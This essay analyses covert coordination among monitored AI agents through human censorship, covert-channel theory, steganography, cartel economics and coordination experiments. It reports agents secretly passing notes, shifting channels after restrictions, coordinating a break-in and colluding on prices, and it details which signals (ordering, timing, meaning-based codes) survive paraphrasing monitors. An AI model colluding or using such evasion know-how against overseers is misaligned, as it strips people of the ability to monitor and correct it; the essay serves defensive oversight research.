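# Covert coordination among monitored AI agents, judged from how people have evaded censors

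## The question and the terms it needs

Covert coordination occurs when parties under observation arrange joint action through something the observer does not recognize as a message. Soldiers writing home past a military censor, bidders in public auctions and bridge partners have all done it. The people watching them have tried many countermeasures, some of which worked. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that carry out tasks with tools such as a command line or a file editor. Companies run these agents in teams, often with every member on the same model, and use software to check what they write and do. Nobody knows how well those checks would catch agents working together against the company's wishes, and the human cases are one of the few sources of evidence.

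### A team that reviews its own work

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic set 45 agents to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects (*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, 2026). Every agent had the same prompt and its own virtual machine. The agents talked on a shared forum and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was new and valid. Three months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) described a team of 1,000 agents that shared a database and a code repository and wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into allowed and forbidden, checked every command and file edit before it ran, and an offline monitor reviewed the team's actions.

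A thought experiment can combine the two. Suppose the members of a team judge each other's findings while a monitor reads their forum, and they want findings accepted that don't deserve it. If one of them posts an offer to trade approvals, the monitor catches it. But a reviewer also chooses between synonyms and decides how to order its points, how long to make the review, when to post it, and which finding to review first. The other members can see all of these choices, but a monitor that looks for suspicious sentences would not check them.

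An instance is one running copy of a model. Many instances can share the same weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. The overseer is the person or body responsible for what the watched parties do, in this case the company. The monitor is the reader, filter or procedure that the overseer uses to inspect messages or actions. A channel is anything one party can vary and another can observe.

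That last definition is deliberately broad, and computer security has long used one about as broad. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, has entries for the *covert storage channel*, where one party writes to a place that another later reads, and the *covert timing channel*, where one party varies its use of a shared resource and another notices the change in response time. Under NIST's *covert channel* entry, such a channel is covert because it breaks the system's security policy even though neither party exceeds its access rights. The same flow of information can therefore be covert under one policy and legal under another, as Gligor (1993) pointed out in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*.

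An unmodelled channel is one the overseer does not treat as able to carry a message. This depends on what the overseer pays attention to, so an overseer can formally forbid all contact and still leave many channels unmodelled.

In 2026, AI agents working on separate tasks at the AI company OpenAI began leaving notes for one another in an internal package store, from which they could fetch software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they used credentials the company had given them for fetching packages, so they didn't need to break in to start. On-call staff noticed the message board in late June, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know of it in early July. Later that month, agents used a board of this kind to coordinate a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers counted roughly 1,200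 agents, all of which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, and more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board within about five days (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

Most of those notes were in fairly plain language. A code is a shared rule that gives an innocent-looking sign a second meaning. Steganography hides the existence of a message, while encryption scrambles its content but leaves the message visible. OpenAI's agents largely didn't need codes or steganography, because nobody with the authority to act was reading that part of the store as correspondence. Codes become necessary once a competent monitor reads the channel.

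Collusion is coordination between watched parties against the interest of the overseer or of third parties. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists it alongside miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together, and conflict, where their goals clash. Whether coordination counts as collusion depends on what the overseer wanted. Martin and colleagues' agents claimed tasks and shared notes through a database because their instructions and tools encouraged it. OpenAI's agents did much the same, but in tests meant to measure each agent alone.

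### Messages, tacit coordination and accidents

If every reviewer in a team approves the same worthless finding, someone may have told them to. In a pricing game that Anthropic ran, three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs each sought their own profit. When given a private channel, they agreed on explicit price floors by the third round.

Agents can also coordinate tacitly, which means their behaviour comes to match without any message passing between them. When Anthropic took away all direct communication, the agents still colluded, matching each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes the same thing among firms that watch and match one another's moves. The listings board is a channel, since rivals see the price a seller sets, but a price there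 conveyed only what the seller was charging. Sellers would be sending messages if they shared a rule that gave a particular price some other meaning.

Parties can coordinate tacitly even without observing each other if they have a focal point, an option each picks because it expects the others to find it obvious.

Or the reviewers may simply have made the same mistake. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started work simultaneously gave their code repository branches the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which betrayal benefits one player but hurts everyone when all do it, the agents settled on the same strategy, betrayed each other at the same time and reduced their own rewards. Their matching behavior is hard to explain as a conspiracy because it hurt all of them.

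These cases differ in what the choice depends on. If an instance would have chosen the same thing when it believed it was alone, the match is an accident. If it chose because of what it saw others do or expected them to do, the coordination is tacit. If it acted on a sign whose second meaning the parties share, there was a message. An overseer who sees only the result usually can't tell which case it is. But an overseer of AI agents, unlike a postal censor, can run the same instance again without the others and see whether it does the same thing.

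The difference matters because the remedies differ. Rewriting the reviewers' posts may break a code, but it won't stop thirty agents from preferring the same branch name. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) rates correlated failures as less risky than coordinated scheming but thinks AI companies underestimate them. He concludes that monitors should always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different model families. A monitor that shares the reviewers' weights may well approve the worthless finding for the same reason they did.

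### What covert coordination requires

Parties who want to coordinate through an unmodelled channel need a shared convention, a channel and a reason to use it.

AI instances may differ most from people in how they establish the convention. *Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents* (Schroeder de Witt, 2023) adapts the prisoners' problem, a thought experiment about two inmates plotting under a warden's eyes, to AI agents. In its version, the inmates know each other from the crime and have already exchanged a secret key. Human conspirators usually need some such meeting, but instances of one model might not, because common training gives them common habits, as the branch names suggest. These habits are not yet a code, but they could help the instances reach one sooner, since each can make a fair guess at how another would interpret a sign.

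On why agents would coordinate covertly, Schroeder de Witt pointed out that they might want to solve a task in ways their overseer would not allow, and that sharing information makes tasks easier. The OpenAI incident supports the second point. An agent has much less reason to share information about a task it can finish alone, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were ones no model had ever solved. Those tasks made up only 198 of the 898 in the test, about 22 percent.

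To last, a price cartel must also keep its members from secretly undercutting one another, since each can gain by doing so. Idowu and colleagues list strong internal monitoring and a credible punishment among the conditions for a stable cartel. *On Tacit versus Explicit Collusion* (Awaya and Krishna, 2014) studies a model in which firms can see neither their rivals' prices nor their rivals' sales. Under conditions the paper identifies, firms that communicate can earn close to what a monopolist would, while firms that do not communicate fall short of that level in every stable pattern of play. Closing a communication channel can therefore weaken a cartel even after its members have reached an agreement.

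It is unclear whether instances of one model need this kind of enforcement. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to get information for the others. Anthropic's agents in the prisoner's dilemma, however, readily betrayed each other. If instances have little to gain from cheating one another, human designs that set conspirators against each other will be much less effective.

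### Where an overseer can act

An overseer can intervene at each requirement. Paraphrasing targets the convention by rewording every message before delivery while keeping its meaning. In the review team, a second model would rewrite each post before the other members saw it. This would probably remove a synonym that stood for "approve mine", but signals based on the time of posting would survive, as would any code based on meaning, such as a convention about which example to mention.

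Channel restriction removes or narrows what a party can vary or observe. The overseer could replace free-text reviews with a fixed form, or release all reviews at the same time. Gligor's guide for builders of US government computer systems covers two such restrictions, eliminating a covert channel and limiting its bandwidth. It also covers auditing, which leaves the channel open and records its use. Limiting bandwidth lowers a channel's capacity, the number of bits it can carry per message after the monitor has acted. A persistent concern is displacement, in which signalling moves to another channel after one is closed. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads and restricted requests to the package store on July 5 and 6. By July 8, agents were passing notes through a different feature of the same store.

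An overseer can also use diverse monitors, which differ in kind so that they do not miss the same things. The review team might use a model from another developer, a statistical check on timing, and a person who reads a sample of the posts, which would add far more than five copies of one model.

Human institutions have relied on two further designs. One is the outcome test, which looks for results that are too good or too well matched, without reading any code. Harrington observed in *Detecting Cartels* (2004) that investigators find cartels either by seeing the firms communicate or by seeing the end result, and an outcome test relies on the end result. The company could have an outsider re-judge some of the approved findings and compare the verdicts. This works whatever channel the agents use, but a mismatch alone would not show whether they colluded or shared a blind spot.

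The other design hides whose finding a reviewer is judging, so the reviewer cannot easily return a favour or punish a broken promise. Sealed-bid auctions weaken cartels in a similar way because, as Idowu and colleagues note, a member can undercut the agreed price without immediate detection. Authorities also reduce the incentive to collude, through fines and through immunity for the first member to confess. With AI agents, reducing that incentive may partly mean removing impossible tasks from the test.

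### How to tell whether a design held up

"It worked" can mean at least five things.

| Measure | What to count | How the figure can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coded messages stopped | Coded messages that never arrive, or arrive unreadable | Somebody has to know how many the parties sent |
| Delay imposed | Time until the parties have a working route again | A short study makes any delay look permanent |
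| Cost to the monitor | Staff, money and computing time | Some of the cost falls on senders, for instance as late mail |
| Innocent messages harmed | Harmless messages that the design blocks, delays or garbles | Most people never complain |
| Change in the final outcome | Movement in the price, score or decision the colluders wanted to shift | Other causes move it too |

In practice, an intervention can succeed by one of these measures and fail by another. Removing the back-channel in Anthropic's pricing game stopped every private message but not the collusion, so it succeeds by the first measure in the table and fails by the last. OpenAI's restrictions on the package store caused very little delay, since tests resumed on July 7 and the new notes began the next day. Investigating coordination after it has happened can also be costly. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises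 and roughly $400,000 in computing credits on their investigation, and still had to hand much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

Harm to innocent messages is easy to overlook because it seldom affects the overseer. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it said that the model's safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and that they triggered in under 5 percent of sessions on average. That figure includes justified triggers, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions wrongly interrupted. Idowu and colleagues warn that agents facing heavy penalties for anything resembling collusion may also give up legitimate cooperation, a harm that is less visible.

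### The evasion nobody caught

A censor's files record the codes that the censor noticed, and rarely the ones that got past. Anyone who treats those files as a fair sample will overestimate how well censors did and how crude the codes were. The evidence on cartels is skewed in the same way. Harrington's examples of how communication between firms comes to light include a member coming forward, an employee stumbling on evidence, and documents surfacing during a planned merger. Known cartels are therefore disproportionately those whose members fell out, kept careless records or had bad luck.

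A smaller bias runs the other way. People who never tried a code because they feared the censor also leave no trace, so archives don't count them as successes for monitoring. We can't tell from an archive alone how much this bias offsets the larger one.

How much this matters depends on the kind of evidence, and it matters most for wartime archives. In a laboratory, the experimenter can see every signal and every result, including successful evasion, but the stakes are small and the setting is artificial. The effect of a change in auction rules can show up in prices even if no one ever reads the bidders' codes.

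AI agents leave logs, which should help, and OpenAI traced its agents' notes back to May. Even so, Wijk and colleagues report that their data missed a small fraction of the communication. Anderson slightly overstates the failure in writing that OpenAI cleared away the original message board without detecting it, given what the on-call staff had noticed in June. But the people in charge did miss the board's importance. The public knows about the board because agents went on to break into another company. If they had used it only to swap answers, the notes might well have stayed out of the record.

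## What theory says about closing a channel

Archives cannot show how much slipped past a monitor, but theory can sometimes set an upper limit. Much of that theory goes back to a puzzle that Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, published in 1984. Two accomplices sit in separate cells and can write to each other only through a warden. He suspects they are planning an escape, so he delivers only letters he can read in full. He allows letters because he hopes to slip in a forgery. The prisoners know this and insist on authenticating each letter with a string of digits that proves who wrote it. The warden agrees because the digits appear to contain no message.

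Prisoners can hide an escape plan in the digits that authenticate a letter, without changing the letter itself. If several strings would authenticate the same letter, the choice among them can carry a message. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons showed that out of r bits of authentication, the prisoners can use l bits for a hidden message and keep r − l bits of protection against forgery. Under conditions he thought quite reasonable, even detecting the channel can be as hard for the warden as breaking the underlying cipher.

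The puzzle came from a real case, which Simmons (1998) recounts in *The history of subliminal channels*. In 1978 the US was considering a system that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Each silo's report would have a digital signature that the Soviets could check and the Americans could not forge. In the puzzle's terms, the US was the warden and the Soviet-built signing equipment was a prisoner sending messages to the Soviets. Simmons realised that the signatures could carry extra bits, at first only a couple. Even two bits would narrow the search for a missile from 1,000 silos to about 250, and ten would identify a single silo.

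According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the US National Security Agency accepted the flaw in theory but thought it easy to prevent in practice, and the US dropped the system because of its cost. The details are uncertain, since one reader of the blog doubted that the missiles were Minutemen and Simmons could no longer follow some of his original notes. In *On The Limits of Steganography*, Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) call the prison story a ruse to interest academics in a problem that was still classified.

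### Wardens who read and wardens who rewrite

A passive warden watches the traffic and raises an alarm, while an active warden alters the messages. English agents altered a message in 1586, when they added a forged postscript to a letter from Mary Queen of Scots to ask the chief plotter for his accomplices' names. Postal censors did the same when they reworded telegrams.

Whether the warden is passive or active affects how much the prisoners must arrange beforehand. Anderson and Petitcolas showed that against a passive warden, two people who never shared a secret can still communicate covertly using a public key, which lets anyone encrypt a message that only the key's owner can decrypt. Anderson and Petitcolas had to relax the assumptions of the prison scenario to get a similar result against an active warden.

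In *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, Desmedt (1988) showed how an active warden can disrupt hidden signals. The sender proves authorship by answering the receiver's questions with numbers, and the warden multiplies those numbers by random ones of his own before passing them on. This removes any pattern the sender put into the numbers, while the receiver's check still works. The sender can still transmit one bit by deliberately making the procedure fail, but the warden can see the failure and punish it. Signals in the timing of messages need a separate remedy.

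Desmedt's warden can scramble the numbers freely because they have no meaning to preserve. Anderson and Petitcolas state more generally that an active warden can close the channel if he understands the medium as well as the prisoners do and if the meaning separates cleanly from the parts that can vary. Neither condition fully holds for ordinary prose.

### Limiting a leak instead of sealing it

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a similar problem in computing. A customer runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from leaking the data to the program's owner. The program could write the data to a file that the owner reads later, much as OpenAI's agents used their package store. It could encode data in the bill for its services. It could also vary how heavily it uses the machine, so that another program notices the change in speed. Lampson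 called this last kind of route a covert channel, meaning one not intended to transfer information at all. He pointed out that any effect on the machine, however small, can carry data with a suitable code.

Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Millen (1987) notes that automated methods for tracing information from variable to variable find real channels but also often flag ones that do not exist.

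A program that calls no other program cannot leak, but Lampson thought such isolation impractical. He proposed masking, in which the customer dictates what goes into each channel. The customer would work out the bill in advance, and the operating system would slow the program or add pointless disk activity until its load matched a set pattern. Since this could be inefficient, he suggested that customers who can tolerate some leakage limit the channel's capacity instead. Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that files and bills could be secured with little overhead. Closing the covert channels, however, seemed to impose a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty", in the words of Purdue University lecture slides summarising his paper.

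The US Defense Department quantified this compromise in its criteria for secure computers, first published in 1983. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, which is part of the criteria, classes anything above 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that rate. Under the guideline, channels below one bit per second are acceptable in most settings, and administrators should be able to audit any that might exceed one bit in ten seconds.

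Gligor explains that the analyst measures a channel under the best conditions for the leaker, with no noise, no other programs running, and no time lost while sender and receiver synchronise. On one system, a channel that worked by filling up a table of files could carry 47.6 bits per second, and one that worked through directories could carry about half a bit per second. Remedies vary just as widely in how much they slow the machine. Many systems number new processes consecutively, which can leak 10 to 500 bits per second. Assigning the numbers at random nearly closes that channel and barely slows the machine. Dividing memory permanently between users closes another channel but can slow the machine badly. The capacities of channels used in parallel also add up, but the official criteria did not require anyone to count the combined capacity.

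These thresholds make sense for the theft of files. At one bit per second, a program could leak about 10,800 characters a day. But a reviewer needs only one bit in total to know whether to approve a colleague's finding. An overseer of AI agents could use the worst-case estimates but would need far lower thresholds.

### Messages that look ordinary

A warden who cannot alter messages can still try to recognise the odd ones. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats this as a statistical test. Let P_C be the probability distribution of ordinary messages and P_S the distribution of messages with something hidden in them. The relative entropy measures the distance between them, where the sum runs over every possible message x:

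D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

If D is zero, the two kinds of traffic are statistically identical and the warden can only guess. He can do slightly better if D is small. When D is 0.1 bits, for example, a warden who never accuses an innocent writer will miss at least 93 percent of the altered messages.

Suppose a writer normally uses "large" nine times in ten and "big" the rest of the time. A code that makes her use each word equally often adds 0.53 bits to D with every such choice, so a patient warden will notice. A code that preserves the nine-to-one ratio would add nothing to D, but each choice would then carry at most 0.47 bits instead of one.

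The definition assumes a warden who knows both distributions and reads messages without changing them. Nobody knows the distribution of innocent messages for text written by language models. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, argue that the requirement is circular, because you would need to know which reasoning is innocent before you could collect a sample of it. Models also differ a lot in how they normally write.

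More traffic should help the warden, since he can estimate the writer's habits better, and Anderson and Petitcolas thought that the rate of safe hidden communication might even fall towards zero. They noted that this could fail if someone had a perfect compressor for, say, audio, because decompressing an encrypted message would then produce a plausible recording. Language models are fairly close to perfect compressors for text. Anwar and colleagues point to practical schemes whose output has exactly the same distribution as innocent output, so no statistical test on the text can detect them. These schemes need control over how a program draws each word from the model's probabilities, which an agent writing in the usual way lacks.

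### Twenty words and a paraphraser

Rewording does not depend on recognising anything. Take a review with 20 places where the writer can use either of two synonyms. It has about a million possible versions, 2 to the power of 20, so the word choices carry at most 20 bits. Now a paraphraser swaps each word for its partner with probability p, independently of the others. By a standard result of information theory, each choice can still carry 1 − H(p) bits, where H is the binary entropy, the receiver's uncertainty about whether a swap happened:

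H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If the paraphraser re-picks a word by tossing a coin, it picks the original half the time, so p is half the share of words it re-picks.

| Share of words re-picked | p | Bits left per choice | Bits left per review | Bits left over 1,000 reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 1 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 22% | 0.11 | 0.50 | 10 | 10,000 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.12 | 2.4 | 2,400 |
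| 88% | 0.44 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 200 |
| All | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Light editing reduces a covert channel's capacity surprisingly little, but thorough editing reduces it more than one might expect. A paraphraser that misses 12 percent of the words leaves only 1 percent of the capacity. Over 1,000 reviews, that 1 percent still adds up to 200 bits, more than the 128 bits of a common encryption key. Swapping every word would be useless, because the receiver could swap them all back.

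The figures are upper limits. To get near them, the parties would need to agree in advance on an error-correcting code spread over many reviews. The overseer also has a simpler option, to write "large" every time, whatever the original said. The word choice then carries no information, and no coin is needed. But the paraphraser must identify all the variations that matter, and the original phrasing may influence a language model's rewording.

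Reading and rewriting also reinforce each other. A sender can make a code harder to spot by spreading each hidden bit over a group of words, but Anderson and Petitcolas observed that this makes the code easier for an active warden to destroy. With groups of three words and p at 0.11, the amount that gets through falls from 10 bits per review to about one.

### What rewording leaves alone

A writer can arrange the ten points of a review in 3,628,800 orders, so the choice of order can carry 21.8 bits, more than all 20 synonyms together. If the writer can also choose which of 44 colleagues to address, that choice can carry another 5.5 bits. The minute of posting within an hour can carry 5.9 more, and silence can also be a signal. A paraphraser that works on one message at a time changes none of these, except perhaps the order.

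Lampson's masking suggests that, besides setting a common release time, the overseer could sort the points by a fixed rule, assign the addressees and require a review from everyone. Each step has a drawback. For example, if the points are sorted by a fixed rule, honest readers can no longer see from their order which matter most, and a fixed release time delays urgent warnings.

Codes based on meaning are harder to stop. Anderson and Petitcolas imagine a short story whose locations spell out a message, which a censor could remove only by reworking the plot. If a reviewer could use any of eight flaws equally well as its main example, its choice can carry three bits. An overseer could prevent this by dictating what the review says, but that would make the reviewer unnecessary.

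### Coordinating with nothing to intercept

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would go to meet somebody in New York if the two had made no arrangement. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He also offered people an imaginary prize for naming the same side of a coin as a partner, and 36 out of 42 said heads. Two of those people picked at random would match about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if they had tossed coins.

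The partners in these games send each other nothing, so they would do just as well if the channel between them had zero capacity. There are no messages for a paraphraser to reword or a censor to read. In Anthropic's experiment with branch names, any two of the 30 agents had about a 35 percent chance of sharing the most popular name.

An overseer can still interfere with what the parties have in common. If each reviewer sees the findings in a different random order and under different labels, "approve the first one" no longer refers to the same finding for all of them. The reviewers could still coordinate on a finding that stood out by its content, such as the only one about passwords.

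### Why cartels need to see cheating

A focal point tells the parties what to do, but gives them no reason to stick to it when betrayal pays. Economists have studied this problem in cartels. Let π_c be a firm's profit per period in the cartel, π_d its profit in a period when it undercuts the others, and π* its profit under normal competition. Let δ, between 0 and 1, measure how much the firm values the next period relative to this one. If the others respond to any undercutting by competing forever after, the firm stays loyal when

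π_c ≥ (1 − δ) π_d + δ π*

which is the standard condition that *Cartel Stability under Quality Differentiation* (2018) uses. With profits of 10 in the cartel, 18 from cheating and 2 under competition, δ must be at least 0.5.

That assumes the others notice. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) adds the probability ρ that a rival detects the cheating, and assumes no false alarms. The firm then stays loyal only if

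δ ≥ (π_d − π_c) / [(π_d − π_c) + ρ(π_c − π*)]

With the same profits, the firm needs a δ of 0.67 when rivals detect half of all cheating, and 0.91 when they detect a tenth. If they detect none, the cartel fails no matter how patient its members are.

Real cartels also have to deal with false alarms. In a model that Edward Green and Robert Porter published in 1984, firms see only the market price, which may drop because someone cheated or because demand was weak. The cartel has to punish low prices even when every firm kept to the agreement, since cheating would otherwise be safe, and the resulting price wars reduce its profits. *Swimming in Dark Water* (2026), an analysis of a road-building cartel in the Swiss canton of Ticino, cites their work when it lists repeated dealings and transparency among the conditions that help collusion. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) points out that when many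 firms are active and cannot talk, a firm may not recognise a rival's price cut as punishment for its own.

George Stigler argued in 1964 that public authorities help cartels when they open sealed bids in public and name each bidder, because the cartel can then see at once who cheated. Auctioneers apply this reasoning when they switch to anonymous bidding, which makes cheating harder for the cartel to detect. In a review team, the overseer could publish only the final verdict on each finding, so that nobody could tell which reviewer had broken a promise. But firms that cannot see each other's actions may make up for it by talking, as Awaya and Krishna's result suggests, so hiding actions works best when communication is also restricted.

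The formula also shows that hiding actions is pointless when the parties gain nothing by betraying each other. In that case π_d − π_c is zero, and so is the patience they need, even if detection is very unlikely. Instances that all want the same outcome would have nothing to gain by betrayal. Hiding whose finding is under review might still hamper them, but the author could mark the finding with a single bit.

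### What a message lets its reader do

Since a single bit can matter that much, a channel's capacity is a poor guide to its danger. Anwar and colleagues instead measure how useful the hidden information is to the receiver. They reason that parties hide information because it helps the receiver do something, so the help should be visible in what the receiver does.

Their test compares the receiver with a sentinel, a trusted agent of similar ability that does not know the code. An auditor gives both a task with known answers, and each tries it with and without the message. The steganographic gap is the receiver's improvement minus the sentinel's. If both score 50 percent without the message, and the receiver scores 90 percent with it and the sentinel 60, their improvements are 40 and 10 percentage points, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing the gap by the receiver's improvement gives a normalised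 gap of 0.75, which means the sentinel missed three quarters of the benefit the receiver got from the message.

Anwar and colleagues tried this on models that they had trained to track a series of coin flips in code words. The normalised gap was 0.92 against a sentinel without the code, 0.29 against one that had learned half of the words, and about zero against an identical copy. They also trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher, and sentinels based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than sentinels based on the newer GPT-5. They suggest that related models may partly decode each other's ciphers, though stricter safeguards in GPT-5 could also explain the result. If related models do decode each other's ciphers better, that complicates Anderson's advice to take monitors from a different model family, because a closely related monitor may be better at reading a code, though worse at noticing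 a mistake that both models make.

A convention can exist even when the gap is zero. The researchers also trained a model to summarise loan applications in a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones. The original model could use the tone to predict loan decisions just as accurately as the trained one, so by this definition nothing was hidden.

In the review team, the auditor would show a post to one of the agents and to an outsider, and test whether the agent learns more from it. The result depends heavily on the task used to measure this. If the task is to judge whether a finding is valid, a code for "approve mine" would not improve the agent's score and might lower it. A better task would be to guess which findings their authors privately considered weak, provided the overseer has logs that show the answer.

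The method assumes that the auditor can intercept a message and replay it to both agents, that both can respond in a setting where their actions do no harm, and that the message has its effect within the test. A signal that means "wait until next month" would escape detection, and so might a receiver that suspects a test and pretends not to understand. Anwar and colleagues reply that pretending convincingly is difficult, because a receiver that ignores the message completely looks suspicious, and one that tries to match the sentinel has to guess how much the sentinel understood. The test can't detect coordination through a focal point, because the instances would match just as well without the message.

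## Laboratory experiments with people who have no permitted way to signal

The capacity formulas apply to a sender and receiver who already share a code, so an overseer can't use them to estimate how often strangers manage to create one. Experimenters can measure this by seating people at separate computers, paying them to coordinate and recording every move. They can also change one rule at a time to see its effect. But nobody in the experiments below was trying to catch the participants, who had no reason to hide what they were doing. The results are therefore much better evidence of how hard it is to create a code than of how hard it is to create one that a watchful monitor would miss.

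### Showing that a movement is a message

Before two people can agree on what a sign means, one of them has to realise that it is a sign. Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie (2009), in *Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication*, studied this problem with the embodied communication game. Two strangers each control a stick man in a box of four squares. The computer colours the squares at random in red, blue, green or yellow, but the boxes always have at least one colour in common. Each player sees both stick men move but sees only the colours in their own box. The pair scores a point if both finish on the same colour, and then the colours change. A pair's result is its longest unbroken run of points, so occasional lucky points over many rounds don't help much.

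The stick men can only move from the centre of one square to the centre of another, which rules out tracing letters. Players have to use the same moves for moving around and for communicating. In about 40 minutes, 7 of 12 pairs worked out a way to communicate, and their longest runs ranged from 14 to 83 points. None of the other five pairs had a run of more than 7 points.

Five of the seven successful pairs developed their signals in roughly the same way. Without communicating, both players first fell into the habit of going to one colour, often red, whenever they had it. Then a player who had no red did something odd, such as running back and forth along one side of the box, to mean "no red". The partner noticed and chose another colour despite having red. After some trial and error the two settled on, say, blue as their second choice, and with repetition the odd movement came to mean "blue".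 They then easily added signs for the remaining colours. In the other two pairs, one player invented a complete system and kept using it until the partner understood it.

To test whether the initial habit mattered, the researchers ran the game with 12 new pairs and one undisclosed change. If a pair scored on a colour, that colour was never available to both players in the next round, so always going to red no longer worked. Any code from the original game would have worked just as well under the new rule, but only 2 of the 12 pairs created one. The average longest run fell from 29 points to 8. With so few pairs, this is only suggestive. Scott-Phillips and colleagues report a p-value of 0.035 for the difference in the number of successful pairs, but Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to small samples, gives about 0.09.

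In 17 of the 24 pairs across both versions, a player apparently tried to signal. The partner caught on in all six of these pairs that already had a default colour, but in only three of the 11 that had none. Perhaps the pairs with a default colour were just better players, so the change of rule is better evidence of cause. But it is plausible that the default itself helped, since people recognise a signal because it departs from what they expected, and without a shared habit they have no such expectation.

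Instances of one model share habits from training, so they might skip the stage where many human pairs got stuck. An overseer who wants to disrupt those habits should do so early, because the changed rule made it harder for pairs to create a code but would not have stopped them from using one they already had.

But anyone who knows the habit can notice when a player breaks it. A monitor watching this game would surely have wondered why a stick man was running in circles. Players under surveillance would need a movement that seems odd to their partner but not to the monitor, and we can't tell from this experiment how many would find one.

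The best pairs also learned to reply. If one player signalled green and the other had none, the second player answered with the sign for a different colour, and they continued until they found one they shared. Pairs that started doing this earlier in the game tended to have longer runs. This suggests that agents who can post but never respond to each other would benefit less from a code, though the researchers did not test that.

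### A pad that garbles letters

In *An Experimental Study of the Emergence of Human Communication Systems*, Galantucci (2005) gave players a channel that was hard to use. Ten pairs moved around four virtual rooms, and each player could see only the room they were in. A pair won a round if both players ended up in the same room after at most one move each, which they could do half the time by chance. They could draw on a pad with a stylus, but the line drifted down the screen and quickly faded, so letters, numerals and most pictures were useless.

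Nine of the ten pairs reached the target score within three hours, in 76 minutes on average, although an experimenter had to keep prompting one of the nine. These pairs had far more time, so their success rate is not directly comparable with the 7 out of 12. After 43 minutes, the full playing time of the embodied communication game including practice, only three of the ten had reached the target. Someone who stopped there could have concluded that garbling the letters was a fairly effective restriction.

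How quickly pairs succeeded depended a lot on their method. Four pairs stopped playing for a while and toured the rooms together, agreeing on a sign for each one. They needed 32 minutes on average. The rest learned signs by using them. A player would see an unfamiliar sign, move to another room, happen to find the partner there and try the same sign later. The five pairs that succeeded this way took 111 minutes on average. Both methods depend on finding out where the partner was when a sign appeared. Agents that start without a code should find it harder to develop one if they never learn how others responded to their posts.

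The pairs invented different codes for the same four rooms. Some numbered the rooms and drew as many strokes as the room's number. Others imitated the icon on each room's floor. Two pairs drew a line whose position showed whether a player was on the left or right of the map, but not whether they were in the upper or lower room. Both pairs still did well because players combined the sign with what they knew about their own location and the layout. A monitor that had decoded one pair's signs would have had trouble with the next pair's. If it had judged the left-right code by its signs alone, it would also have underestimated how well the code worked.

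Eight of the pairs went on to play a game with nine rooms, in which they scored by catching a prey together and lost points by meeting anywhere else. All eight solved it within an hour. Galantucci then had them play for five minutes with the pad switched off and five with it on. They averaged 7 points without the pad and 21 with it, and six pairs still gained points without it. Most pairs had developed silent search routines that kept the players out of each other's way. In a harder game with 16 rooms and enemies that chased the players, the averages were −2 without the pad and 10 with it. An overseer therefore gains less by closing a channel when the parties can do more of the task by routine.

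### Matching without any signal

Two people who cannot communicate may both name roses because each guessed the other would, or just because both like roses. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, separated these explanations by comparing people who simply chose an option with people who tried to choose the same one as a partner. The first group's matching rate gives a baseline for coincidence, and any matching above it comes from trying to coordinate. An overseer could make the same comparison with AI instances by asking some just to choose and telling others to match.

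In Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden's *Coordination when there are restricted and unrestricted options* (2017), 100 students tried to match an anonymous partner in 16 categories, such as flowers, colours and car manufacturers. For half of the categories they could name anything, and for the other half they chose from a list of five. The researchers measured coordination as the chance that two randomly picked people gave the same answer. If N people answer and m_g of them give answer g, that chance is

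c = Σ m_g(m_g − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

With a free choice, the rate at which people's answers matched ranged from 18 percent for positive numbers to 85 percent for sports. The average across the 16 categories was 45 percent with a free choice and 41 percent with a list. People picking at random from five options would match 20 percent of the time.

The researchers hypothesized that shorter lists would make matching easier. They found significantly more matching with a free choice in six categories and with a list in only one, metals. However, four of those six results are significant only at the lenient 10 percent level. I would be more cautious than their headline and conclude only that the lists made little difference overall.

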